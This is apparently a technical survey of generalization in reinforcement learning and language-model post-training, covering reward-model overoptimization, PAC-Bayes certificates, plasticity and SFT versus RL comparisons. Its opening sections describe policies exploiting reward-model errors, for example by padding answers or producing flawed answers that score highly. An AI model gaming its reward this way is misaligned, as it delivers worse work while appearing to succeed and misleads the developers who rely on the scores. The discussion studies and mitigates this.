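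The reward model in language-model training is a supervised predictor fitted to judgements of earlier outputs. It usually stays fixed while the policy changes, which seems to match the standard picture of reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between the reward model's accuracy on the earlier outputs and on the optimized policy's outputs. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are usually better, and a policy that maximizes the model's score may then pad its answers.

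A few badly scored answers can cause serious harm. Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them exactly right. The other 1% have a flaw that makes them worthless, but the reward model scores them 1, above all the others. The average error is only 0.01. Now suppose the model writes N answers to a question and we keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling.

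| N | Chance that the chosen answer is flawed | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.918 | 0.822 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.996 | 0.362 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The score keeps rising with N, but true quality peaks at around N = 10 and then collapses. Testing the reward model on random answers may not reveal the problem, because 37% of 100-answer tests contain no flawed answer.

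Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-N sampling and produce a policy that gives only flawed answers. This policy's KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.01) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that averages less than 0.005 nats per token, so changes that look small at each token can make the policy useless.

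Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated overoptimization in language models in 2022. They optimized against a learned reward model and treated the score from a stronger one as the true quality. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the stronger model's score eventually fell with more optimization, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that, for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to lead to a policy with high regret, meaning a return far below the best possible. But for a given data distribution, a low enough error rules out high regret. In the example, an average error below 0.0001 would mean the reward model overrates the flawed answers by less than 0.01 on average. The rarer the flawed answers are, the lower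 the error has to be.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of the same form as C × e for training with a KL penalty. The loss from using the wrong reward is at most the product of a constant, the variance of the reward error on the labelled outputs, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the relevant optimized models to its probability in the labelled sample. In the example, flawed answers make up 1% of the original model's outputs and can make up all of the optimized model's, so the ratio can reach 100.

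### What do the remedies cost?

The most common protection is a KL penalty. The policy π′ then maximizes its average score minus λ × KL(π′‖π), where π is the original model and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example with 1% flawed answers, this gives:

| Penalty strength λ | Share of flawed answers | Average true quality |
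|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.49 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the damage but also most of the improvement, because it discourages moves towards good and flawed answers alike. The developer can't find the best λ from the scores, which keep rising as the penalty gets weaker, and has to measure true quality separately. Training programs also have to estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers and may clip extreme values. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) accounts for this in its theory.

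A weak penalty can be a problem even if the reward is exactly right. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the original model is twice as likely to give a second-best answer as the best one, and its other answers earn nothing. Gradient training first moves probability from the zero-reward answers to the second-best one. The expected reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best answer falls to the order of e^(−1/(4√ε)), where ε is how close to the best possible reward the policy eventually gets. For ε = 0.0001, this is about one in a hundred billion, so the learner would almost never sample the best answer. A strong penalty would keep the policy near the original model, but the paper proves that staying within ε of the best reward requires a weak one.

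Fresh labels address the cause more directly. Developers can collect human judgements of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat, much as DAgger uses expert labels for the states the learner visits. Each round requires new annotations and another training run.

Dandapanthula and colleagues study how to choose answers for labelling when labels are scarce. In their simplified model, K different flawed answers have a small combined probability, and labelling an answer corrects only that answer's score. With K = 100, a combined probability of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, even 7,100 labels on the original model's answers are too few. The overrated answers that remain make up almost all of the optimized model's output when optimization is strong.

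Their method, envelope sampling, instead starts from the model optimized against the uncorrected scores and gives extra weight to its less likely answers. It needs only about 1,500 labels. If the flawed answers had a total probability of only 0.1%, sampling from the original model would require about 71,000 labels, while envelope sampling would still need about 1,500. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, correcting the scores with envelope samples reduced exploitation of scoring errors, whereas using samples from the original model did not. The method assumes that the true reward is close to the existing scores, which developers usually cannot verify.

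Developers can also apply pessimism to learned rewards by training several reward models and lowering an answer's score when their scores for it differ. This multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring, and it penalizes good but unusual answers. It can also miss errors that the reward models share. If the judgements used to train them included no examples of a particular kind of flawed answer, all the models may overrate such answers by a similar amount, and the penalty will be close to zero.

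## What can be proved or predicted about neural-network policies?

Most of the guarantees so far depend on the size or complexity of the whole policy class. For neural networks, such bounds are usually vacuous, meaning they allow a gap larger than the range of possible returns. Lyle explains that one architecture can express an enormous set of functions, and classical bounds weaken as that set grows. These bounds also have to cover policies that memorize, like those in the maze experiments. A useful prediction therefore has to depend on more than the architecture, such as which policy training found or how training reached it.

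### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") charges the learner for moving away from a starting guess, rather than for the size of the class. The learner fixes a distribution μ over policies, called the prior, before seeing the data. Afterwards it chooses a second distribution ρ, the posterior, and acts by drawing a policy from ρ. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, state the general form. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once,

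average true loss ≤ average training loss + (1/κ) × [ KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(1/δ) + Ψ ].

Both averages are over policies drawn from ρ, and a policy's loss is minus its return. The learner chooses the positive number κ in advance. Ψ measures how much the training loss fluctuates around the true loss, and it is at most κ²/(8n) for n independent losses between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are 1,024 policies, a uniform prior, 532 samples that are fair to all of them, and δ = 0.05. If ρ puts all its probability on one policy, the KL term is ln 1,024, or 6.9. With the best κ, the gap is at most 0.097, close to the 0.1 that the union bound gave. But if half of the policies do equally well and ρ is uniform over them, the KL term is ln 2, or 0.69, and the bound on the gap falls to 0.059.

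For a network, ρ is usually a bell curve centred on the trained weights. If the prior is a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, the KL term is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.01, moving 65,536 weights by 0.01 each gives a KL term of 32,768, while moving them by 0.001 each gives about 328. A small KL term therefore requires a prior centred close to the trained weights. The prior can be chosen using earlier training data, as long as the bound is computed on a new sample.

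### A bound for dependent steps

The steps within an episode are not independent, since each state depends on the one before. Zitouni and colleagues handle this with the mixing time, which measures how many steps it takes for the process to forget where it was. For n episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and R_max, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true return ≥ average weighted return − √( R_max² × (1 − γ^(2H)) / (n(1 − γ²)) × τ × (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ)) ).

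The averages are again over policies drawn from ρ. The returns are importance-weighted because the episodes may come from a separate behaviour policy. τ is a scaled mixing time and is at least 4 by definition.

The factor 1/(1 − γ²) comes from adding up the squared influence of each step, since a reward at step h contributes at most γ^(h−1) × R_max. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds relied on the Bellman error and required a number of episodes that grew as 1/(1 − γ)⁴. The new bound reduces this to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the two factors are 100 million and 100.

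The table shows how much the bound subtracts from the measured return for γ = 0.99, 100 episodes of 500 steps, rewards of up to 1 and δ = 0.1. The discounted return is at most 99.

| τ | KL term of 0 | KL term of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 71.8 |
| 1,000 | 36.5 | 227 |

For comparison, we could fix one policy, run it for 100 new episodes and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the returns. The resulting bound subtracts 10.7 and doesn't depend on a mixing time. Even with a KL term of 0, the new bound is better than this one only when τ is below about 85, because a long episode then contains many nearly independent stretches.

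### Do the importance weights keep the bound valid?

Large importance weights would break the assumption that weighted rewards stay below R_max, so Zitouni and colleagues propose clipping every weight at some maximum M. If returns are never negative, clipping can only lower the weighted return, so a lower bound on the clipped return is also a lower bound on the true return. That bound may be very weak. For the right policy in the ten-step lock, clipping the weight of 1,024 to 1 lowers the expected estimate from 1 to about 0.001.

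The software used in the experiments instead rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This can raise a weight, though Zitouni and colleagues describe it as equally conservative. Two episodes with true weights of 0.1 would each get 0.5, which makes the estimated return too high.

The proof also has a gap when the weights differ from 1. It assumes that changing one step of an episode affects only the rewards from that step onwards, but an importance weight multiplies the whole return. Suppose an episode has 500 steps with a reward of 1 each, and changing the last action reduces its weight from 1 to 0.5. The weighted return then falls by about 50, but the proof allows for a change of only 0.007. The argument is sound when a policy is evaluated on its own episodes, because every weight is then 1.

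### Certificates during training

Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method that trains a policy and a value estimate on stored experience. Every 20,000 steps, their version, PB-SAC, computes a new certificate, a guaranteed lower limit on the return. They tested it on four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, for a million steps each.

PB-SAC learned about as well as ordinary Soft Actor-Critic. On HalfCheetah, the certificates became informative within 100,000 steps and generally tightened as the policy improved, and the pattern was similar for the other robots. The paper plots the certified returns but does not list their values. On a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, PB-SAC eventually outperformed both Soft Actor-Critic and an earlier PAC-Bayes method designed for exploration.

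The mixing time, τ, is the least reliable input. The program estimates it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards and state features fades, and an estimate that is too low makes the certificate tighter than is justified. On HalfCheetah, the experimenters also tried fixed values of τ from 1 to 1,000, and they report that the certificates remained meaningful even at 1,000. The tightest certificates, which use values of τ below 4, do not count as guarantees because the definition of the mixing time rules out those values.

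Each certificate may also fail with probability 0.1. A million steps produce about 50 certificates, so a developer who wants all of them to hold at once should use δ = 0.002. The smaller δ has little effect when the KL term is large. With a KL term of 100, it increases the amount subtracted by about 2%.

### One behaviour policy or many?

The theorem assumes that a single behaviour policy collected all the episodes, but Soft Actor-Critic learns from a replay buffer, which stores past steps from all of the learner's policies so far. The buffer in these experiments has room for a million steps, so it never discards any. The learner also draws single steps from the buffer at random, which loses the order that the mixing-time argument relies on.

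PB-SAC trains on off-policy data but avoids the problem by computing its certificate from new, nearly on-policy data instead of the buffer. At each update, it runs its current average policy for 100 new episodes, uses some of them to choose ρ, and computes the bound on the rest. The episodes are 500 steps long, so a certificate can take 50,000 steps, more than twice the 20,000 training steps between updates.

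A bound for the buffer itself could weight each episode according to the policy that produced it. The weighted return would still have the right expected value, even though earlier episodes influenced the choice of that policy. Seldin and colleagues developed PAC-Bayes bounds for sequences with this kind of dependence in 2011 and 2012. But the weights of the oldest episodes would vary enormously, for the reasons given in the third section.

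### A posterior built from regret

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) do weight each episode by its own policy, but they do so to predict which policies a learner will prefer as its data grow.

In supervised learning, Bayes' rule answers this question. A labelled sample gives every predictor a likelihood, the probability that the predictor assigns to the recorded labels. Episodes show how well the policy that produced them did, but they give no such direct score to any other policy. Elliott and colleagues therefore start from regret, the shortfall from the best possible return. Let g(τ) be the best expected return from an episode's starting state minus the return that the episode earned. If policy θ_i produced episode τ_i, the estimated regret of any policy θ is

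G_n(θ) = (1/n) × the sum over i of [ D_θ(τ_i) / D_θi(τ_i) ] × g(τ_i),

and the posterior is proportional to

prior(θ) × exp( −nβ × G_n(θ) ),

where β is a positive constant. A policy with low estimated regret gets a high probability, and the preference sharpens as n grows.

### The local learning coefficient

The posterior also depends on how many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well. The local learning coefficient λ measures this. Around a minimum of the regret, the volume of weight settings with regret within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero.

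Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and its regret is θ². The values of θ with regret at most ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = ½. If the regret is θ⁴ instead, the length is 2ε^¼, so λ = ¼. Making ε a hundred times smaller shortens the first interval by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of only about 3.2. A policy with a low λ is therefore less sensitive to its exact weights, and in this sense it is simpler. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but it can be much smaller in a neural network, where many changes to the weights have almost no effect.

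With β = 1, the posterior probability of the region around a minimum θ₀ is proportional to e^(−F), where

F ≈ n × G_n(θ₀) + λ × ln n.

The quantity F is called the free energy. Its regret term grows in proportion to n and its complexity term in proportion to ln n, so a simpler policy with higher regret can have the lower free energy when n is small, but the policy with lower regret has the lower free energy once n is large enough. The switch comes at the value of n where n / ln n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret.

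For example, if a better policy has a λ that is 98 higher and a regret that is 0.1 lower, the switch comes abruptly at about 8,900 episodes. Ignoring smaller terms, the simple policy is 24,000 times as probable as the better one after 8,800 episodes, but the better policy is 2,200 times as probable after 9,000.

This theory is also connected to PAC-Bayes bounds. For the posterior in one such region, n times the average estimated regret plus the KL term is exactly F. Dividing by n gives a complexity penalty of about λ × ln n / n, which for n = 10,000 is 0.026 when λ = 28 and 0.30 when λ = 329. This alone does not guarantee anything about the true regret, because a complete bound must also limit Ψ, which is difficult when importance weights are large.

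### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a mouse looking for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse sees the whole grid and gets a reward only for reaching the cheese, discounted by the number of steps. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with the plain policy gradient. There are only 14,520 states, so the experimenters could calculate the regret exactly.

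The regret fell in sudden drops separated by long plateaus, and the estimated λ jumped upwards at each drop. The table gives its average over 25 training runs.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Goes to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

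An ordinary model with a λ of 329 would have about 660 parameters, far fewer than this network. To estimate λ, the experimenters sampled weights near those of the trained network and measured the average rise in regret.

They chose the settings for these 25 runs because those settings most often produced both transitions. When rewards were discounted less and the cheese was placed randomly more often, the mouse skipped phase 2. The estimated λ also declined gradually in phase 3, although the policy hardly changed. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), most of the same researchers found that several other measures of complexity declined with it. The network was still simplifying how it represented the policy, but the mouse's behaviour did not reveal this.

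### What the theorem covers

The theorem describes the posterior as n goes to infinity, for independent episodes. It requires that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. This holds if the network can represent an optimal policy and the environment is deterministic, even if the starting state is random. The two-decision drive from the first section fails this requirement because a parked van blocks the right turn at random, so the best expected return is 0.9, but a successful drive earns 1.

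The formula for F also requires a limit on the variance of the weighted estimates. This condition holds automatically where the regret is as low as possible, but one has to check it separately at other minima. Phases 1 and 2 are not optimal, so the formula applies to them only if the condition holds there.

The theorem also does not directly apply to gradient training. A gradient learner follows a single path through the weights, whereas the posterior can jump from one region to another. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between gradient training and the posterior an open problem, and they treat the stages as a prediction to test. The mouse experiment supports this prediction in one small environment.

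If the prediction holds more widely, it would help explain the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. In training, running to the end and getting the coin had the same regret. The posterior then puts more weight on whichever policy is simpler, and this weight grows with more data of the same kind. Once some levels separate the two aims, the posterior eventually favours the better policy, but this may take many episodes. With a difference of 0.01 in regret and 203 in λ, as between phases 2 and 3, it would take about 250,000.

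### Lasting effects of early data

Both theories evaluate policies without following the network through training, where early data can leave lasting effects.

In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Igl, Farquhar and colleagues isolated this effect by imitating reinforcement learning's changing data in image classification. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 passes through the data. During the first 1,000 passes, they altered the training set in one of three ways and gradually reduced the alteration to nothing. For the last 1,500 passes, they always used the full, correct training set.

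| Training data in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, drawn again at every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stay the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the images, growing to the full set | 0.18% | 23.4% |

The growing set resembles the data collected by a policy that reaches new states as it improves, and the wrong labels resemble the errors of a value estimate that is still being learned. Starting with few images led to about 860 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Test accuracy had levelled off by the end, so more training on the correct data would probably not have recovered the lost accuracy. The final training set and the network were the same in all four cases, and the training errors were almost equal, so a bound that uses only these three quantities cannot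 explain the differences in test error.

Igl and colleagues suggest that networks reuse features they have already learned, even when better ones are available. To test this, they trained networks on altered data and then on the correct data. They measured how useful the early features were by training only a new last layer on the correct data. Features that gave about 60% accuracy harmed the final result most, while nearly useless ones, at about 30%, did little harm. Networks with the least useful features recovered well, which is also evidence against the explanation that the networks had lost their ability to change.

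The damage did not affect the networks' predictions on the training images. A freshly initialized network trained to copy those predictions, without seeing the true labels, reached the same test accuracy as a normally trained network. Igl and colleagues used this idea in ITER, a reinforcement learning method that periodically replaces the agent's network with a new one trained to imitate it. ITER improved PPO's average test return on selected Procgen games with 500 training levels. In Climber, it raised test returns without raising training returns.

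### Learning the rough parts first

When a network learns a value function by temporal-difference learning, its training targets also change as it learns, because the target for each state's value is the reward plus the network's current estimate for the next state.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues show in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this affects what the network learns first. They split the value function into components, each with a number m such that the component's average value over possible next states is m times its value at the current state. When values are stored in a table with a separate entry for each state, a component's error shrinks over training time t as e^(−(1 − γm)t).

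In a loop of two states that the agent visits in turn, the average of their values is a component with m = 1 and the difference is a component with m = −1. With γ = 0.99, the error in the difference shrinks at a rate of 1.99 and the error in the average at a rate of 0.01, about 200 times more slowly. Temporal-difference learning therefore picks up sharp differences between neighbouring states long before their general level. Fitting the observed returns directly would shrink both errors at the same rate.

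A network that first fits such rough targets may learn to treat every state separately. To test this, the experimenters updated a network on one state and measured how much its predictions for other states changed. In Atari games with frequent rewards, value-learning networks behaved more like lookup tables after training than before. Policy networks generalized more between states.

The same paper also trained fresh networks to copy PPO agents that had learned from only ten Procgen levels. The copies did clearly better on new levels in five games, including BigFish and Climber. The paper attributes this to the copies having fixed targets and no temporal-difference updates. This may only partly explain the gain, because earlier research cited by Igl and colleagues found that training a new network to copy an old one can improve test accuracy even when the data never change.

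### Loss of plasticity and generalization

Researchers now study such effects as "loss of plasticity", a network's declining ability to learn from new data. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines plasticity as the share of a network's initial loss on a test task that a fixed number of training steps can remove. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5, plasticity is 0.75.

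This definition concerns only how well the network can fit new data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from primacy bias, where early data make the network generalize worse on later tasks. The networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment had primacy bias but no trouble fitting the final training set.

The paper links primacy bias to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Weights tend to grow during training, and with common optimizers such as Adam, making them ten times larger makes the effective rate ten times smaller. The network may then fit new data without revising its old features. Temporarily raising the effective rate again improved generalization in reinforcement learning and in image classification with a growing data set. The increase has to be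 temporary because fine adjustments need small steps.

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) trained agents through three cycles of changing tasks and measured how much the gap between training and test returns widened from the first cycle to the third. Networks with sigmoid units kept a moderate ability to learn, but in several tasks the gap widened more for them than for other networks. A network can therefore keep improving in training while less of the improvement carries over to new conditions, which is why one should measure both its ability to learn and its ability to generalize.

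A network's plasticity may conflict with its ability to generalize. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) analyse regions of weight space that gradient descent cannot leave once it enters them. They find that processes that help a network generalize on fixed data, such as compressing its representations into fewer dimensions, also push it towards these regions. This is acceptable in supervised learning, where the data will not change, but a reinforcement learner may still need to learn about states it has not reached yet.

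*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is less severe when the environment changes gradually than when it changes abruptly. Small policy updates, like those of PPO, might therefore protect a network's ability to keep learning. But they may not protect its generalization, since all three alterations in the CIFAR-10 experiment faded out over 1,000 passes and still did lasting harm.

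## Do models trained on their own samples generalize better than models trained on a fixed set?

Developers usually adapt a language model to a new task in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a fixed set of written answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the current model writes fresh answers to a set of prompts, and a fixed checker scores them. The best-known summary of how the two compare comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). Several later papers have tried to explain its result, and others have disputed it.

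### The two objectives

Write x for a prompt, y for an answer and π₀ for the model before training. Let r(x, y) be 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. Then

SFT maximizes the average of log π(y | x), over a fixed set of pairs (x, y).

Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward r(x, y), where x comes from a fixed set of prompts and y from the model's distribution π(· | x).

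Developers often subtract the KL penalty described earlier, λ × KL(π‖π₀), from the second objective. Both methods work from a fixed set of prompts, so the difference lies in the answers. The gradients show it more clearly:

SFT: the average of [gradient of log π(y | x)], over the recorded answers

Reinforcement learning: the expected value of r(x, y) × [gradient of log π(y | x)], over the current model's answers

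With rewards of 0 and 1, the plain policy gradient therefore trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and new ones are sampled as the model changes. GRPO, the usual method for language models, also makes wrong answers less likely. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

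### Learning, transfer and retention

"Generalizes better" can mean three things in these comparisons: learning (improvement on new problems of the kind used in training), transfer (improvement on tasks that differ from the training task), and retention (keeping abilities the model already had). Ren, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) that many comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning measure retention rather than newly acquired generalization. A low score on a changed task can come from failed transfer or from a lost ability, and we need the starting model's score to tell which.

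### Card sums and street directions

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In a card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, a change stated in the prompt. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It answers with compass directions in training and with "left" and "right" in the test. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images. Two more tests keep the training rules but change the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

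Both methods started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after a first round of SFT and used the same amount of computation. The table gives scores as percentages. For navigation with new direction words, the score is the percentage of correct steps.

| What changed in the test | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
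| Direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

With new direction words in text, the two methods are 90.5 points apart, but 79.5 of those points come from SFT's decline. The starting model could already use "left" and "right" and lost that ability during SFT, so the gap is mainly evidence about retention. In the new cities, the methods are 66.7 points apart, and 61.1 of those points come from reinforcement learning's improvement, which is evidence of transfer. In the card game with new values, reinforcement learning gained only about three points.

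Some of the advantage depended on the set-up. The model could revise its answer after feedback from the checker. Training raised the card-game score under new values by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten. Reinforcement learning also needed initial SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model in the card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker could not extract a result. When reinforcement learning started from a model with too much SFT, it could not restore performance under the new rules.

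### Finding a way through unfamiliar rooms

In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) trained agents from scratch, so they had no earlier abilities to lose. A simulated robot had to reach a given point in a building, using a camera and its distance and direction from the goal. The training set had four buildings with 2,000 start-goal pairs in each. One agent learned by behaviour cloning from the shortest paths computed by a planning program. Another learned from its own attempts using PPO.

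On the training pairs, the cloned agent reached the goal about 96% of the time. On new pairs in the same buildings, PPO succeeded in 96.75% of trials and the cloned agent did clearly worse. PPO also did better in 14 new buildings. When Song doubled the number of demonstrations, the gap nearly closed on a measure that gives less credit for longer routes, but PPO still reached the goal much more often.

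Song's explanation is that PPO joins pieces of earlier attempts, mostly failed ones, into new routes. The experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism, and a simpler explanation may be that PPO had practised in the places its own mistakes led to, while the cloned agent had not. The cloned agent's success rate equalled its length-adjusted score, which means that it took the shortest path whenever it reached the goal. It apparently never recovered from a detour, which is a familiar weakness of behaviour cloning.

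Song also argues that PPO's advantage would remain with unlimited demonstrations. This is plausible for this task because the planner knows the building's map while the cloned agent sees only camera images, so the agent cannot copy the planner exactly in a building it has never seen. The map also helped PPO during training, through a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal. Without this reward, PPO failed completely. The comparison is therefore evidence that an agent learns and transfers better from its own attempts, but only for training with much richer feedback than a checker's verdict on a finished answer.

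### Staying close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation for the difference in retention. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each method, they tried dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. SFT reached similar performance on the new skill only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

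The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting best. To study this more precisely, the experimenters used a small network that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models.

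In the digit task, any even digit counts as a correct answer to an even image, so there are many perfect policies. Suppose the starting network sees a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and some odd digit with 0.2. Three ways of reaching perfect accuracy on this image differ in how far they move the network:

| New policy for this image | KL divergence from the starting network |
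|---|---|
| "4" with probability 0.75, "8" with 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Always "4" | 0.51 |
| Always "8" | 1.61 |

The policy in the top row simply removes the wrong answers and rescales the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest policy that is always right, and that under suitable conditions the policy gradient converges to the closest perfect policy that the model can represent. An SFT data set may instead label every such image "8", which is equally correct but much further away. (The theorem measures the divergence of the new policy from the old one. The divergence in the other direction predicted forgetting slightly better.)

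Two further tests separate the effect of how far the model moves from the effect of the training method. In the first, the experimenters computed the labels that give perfect accuracy with the least movement, and SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the second, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. Training on wrong answers made little difference. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the current model's correct answers behaved like GRPO, and a method that trained on fixed examples of both right and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

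Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large change on the new task damages old skills. Their law also describes forgetting rather than transfer, and a model can stay close to its starting point without transferring anything.

### Does a fixed sample of the model's own answers work?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured both learning and retention. In the table, the gain is the improvement on the trained task, in percentage points, and the loss is the average decline on other tasks. A negative loss is a slight improvement. The SFT answers came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

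| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic game | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
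| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic game | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT learned more in three of the six cases and GRPO learned more in the other three, so neither method has a general advantage in learning. GRPO retained more in all six cases.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of GRPO one at a time. Without the KL penalty, the trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler policy-gradient method without GRPO's comparison within groups learned less, but it also forgot little. They conclude that the models forget little mainly because they train on fresh answers from the current model. In their experiments, KL divergence did not always predict forgetting.

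One of their results is hard to explain with the theory of small movements. They trained models on the starting model's own correct answers, collected once before training. By Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, the distribution of such answers is the perfect policy closest to the starting model, yet models trained on them forgot much more than models trained with GRPO to a similar gain. This is probably because a fixed sample contains only a few of the correct answers. If the network in the digit example trains repeatedly on a single recorded "4", it learns to always answer "4", with a divergence of 0.51 instead of 0.22. Long answers can be worded in far more ways, so learning to give only one wording can move the model much further.

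Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely solved the problem. This version of SFT learned at least about as much as SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. The answers can come from a slightly earlier version of the model being trained, but they have to be replaced as the model changes.

Chen and colleagues also explain why the result surprised people. When the recorded answers come from the best policy π*, SFT minimizes KL(π*‖π), which heavily penalizes a model for leaving out anything π* does. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π‖π*), which allows a model to cover only one part of π*, so one would expect it to forget more. It did in a simulation where the policy was a single bell curve. By the time the policy covered 90% of the new task, reinforcement learning had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the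 old task, against 0.64 for SFT. When the policy had two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, reinforcement learning moved only the second and left the first almost intact, while SFT shifted probability from the old curve to the new one and lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model with many separate skills probably resembles the case with two curves, but the simulation doesn't prove this.

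### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning selects its training problems. If all eight answers in a GRPO group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the gradient is zero. When the model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups contain both right and wrong answers. When it solves a problem 1% or 99% of the time, only about 8% do. SFT trains on every problem in its set, including those far too hard for the model.

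Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested whether this selection matters. They had a model that handles images and text answer each training problem eight times. They called a problem easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. Then they applied SFT separately to easy, medium and hard sets of equal size. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on photographs of 100 types of object.

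| Training problems | New photographs of the same kind | Artistic renditions | Unusually difficult photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
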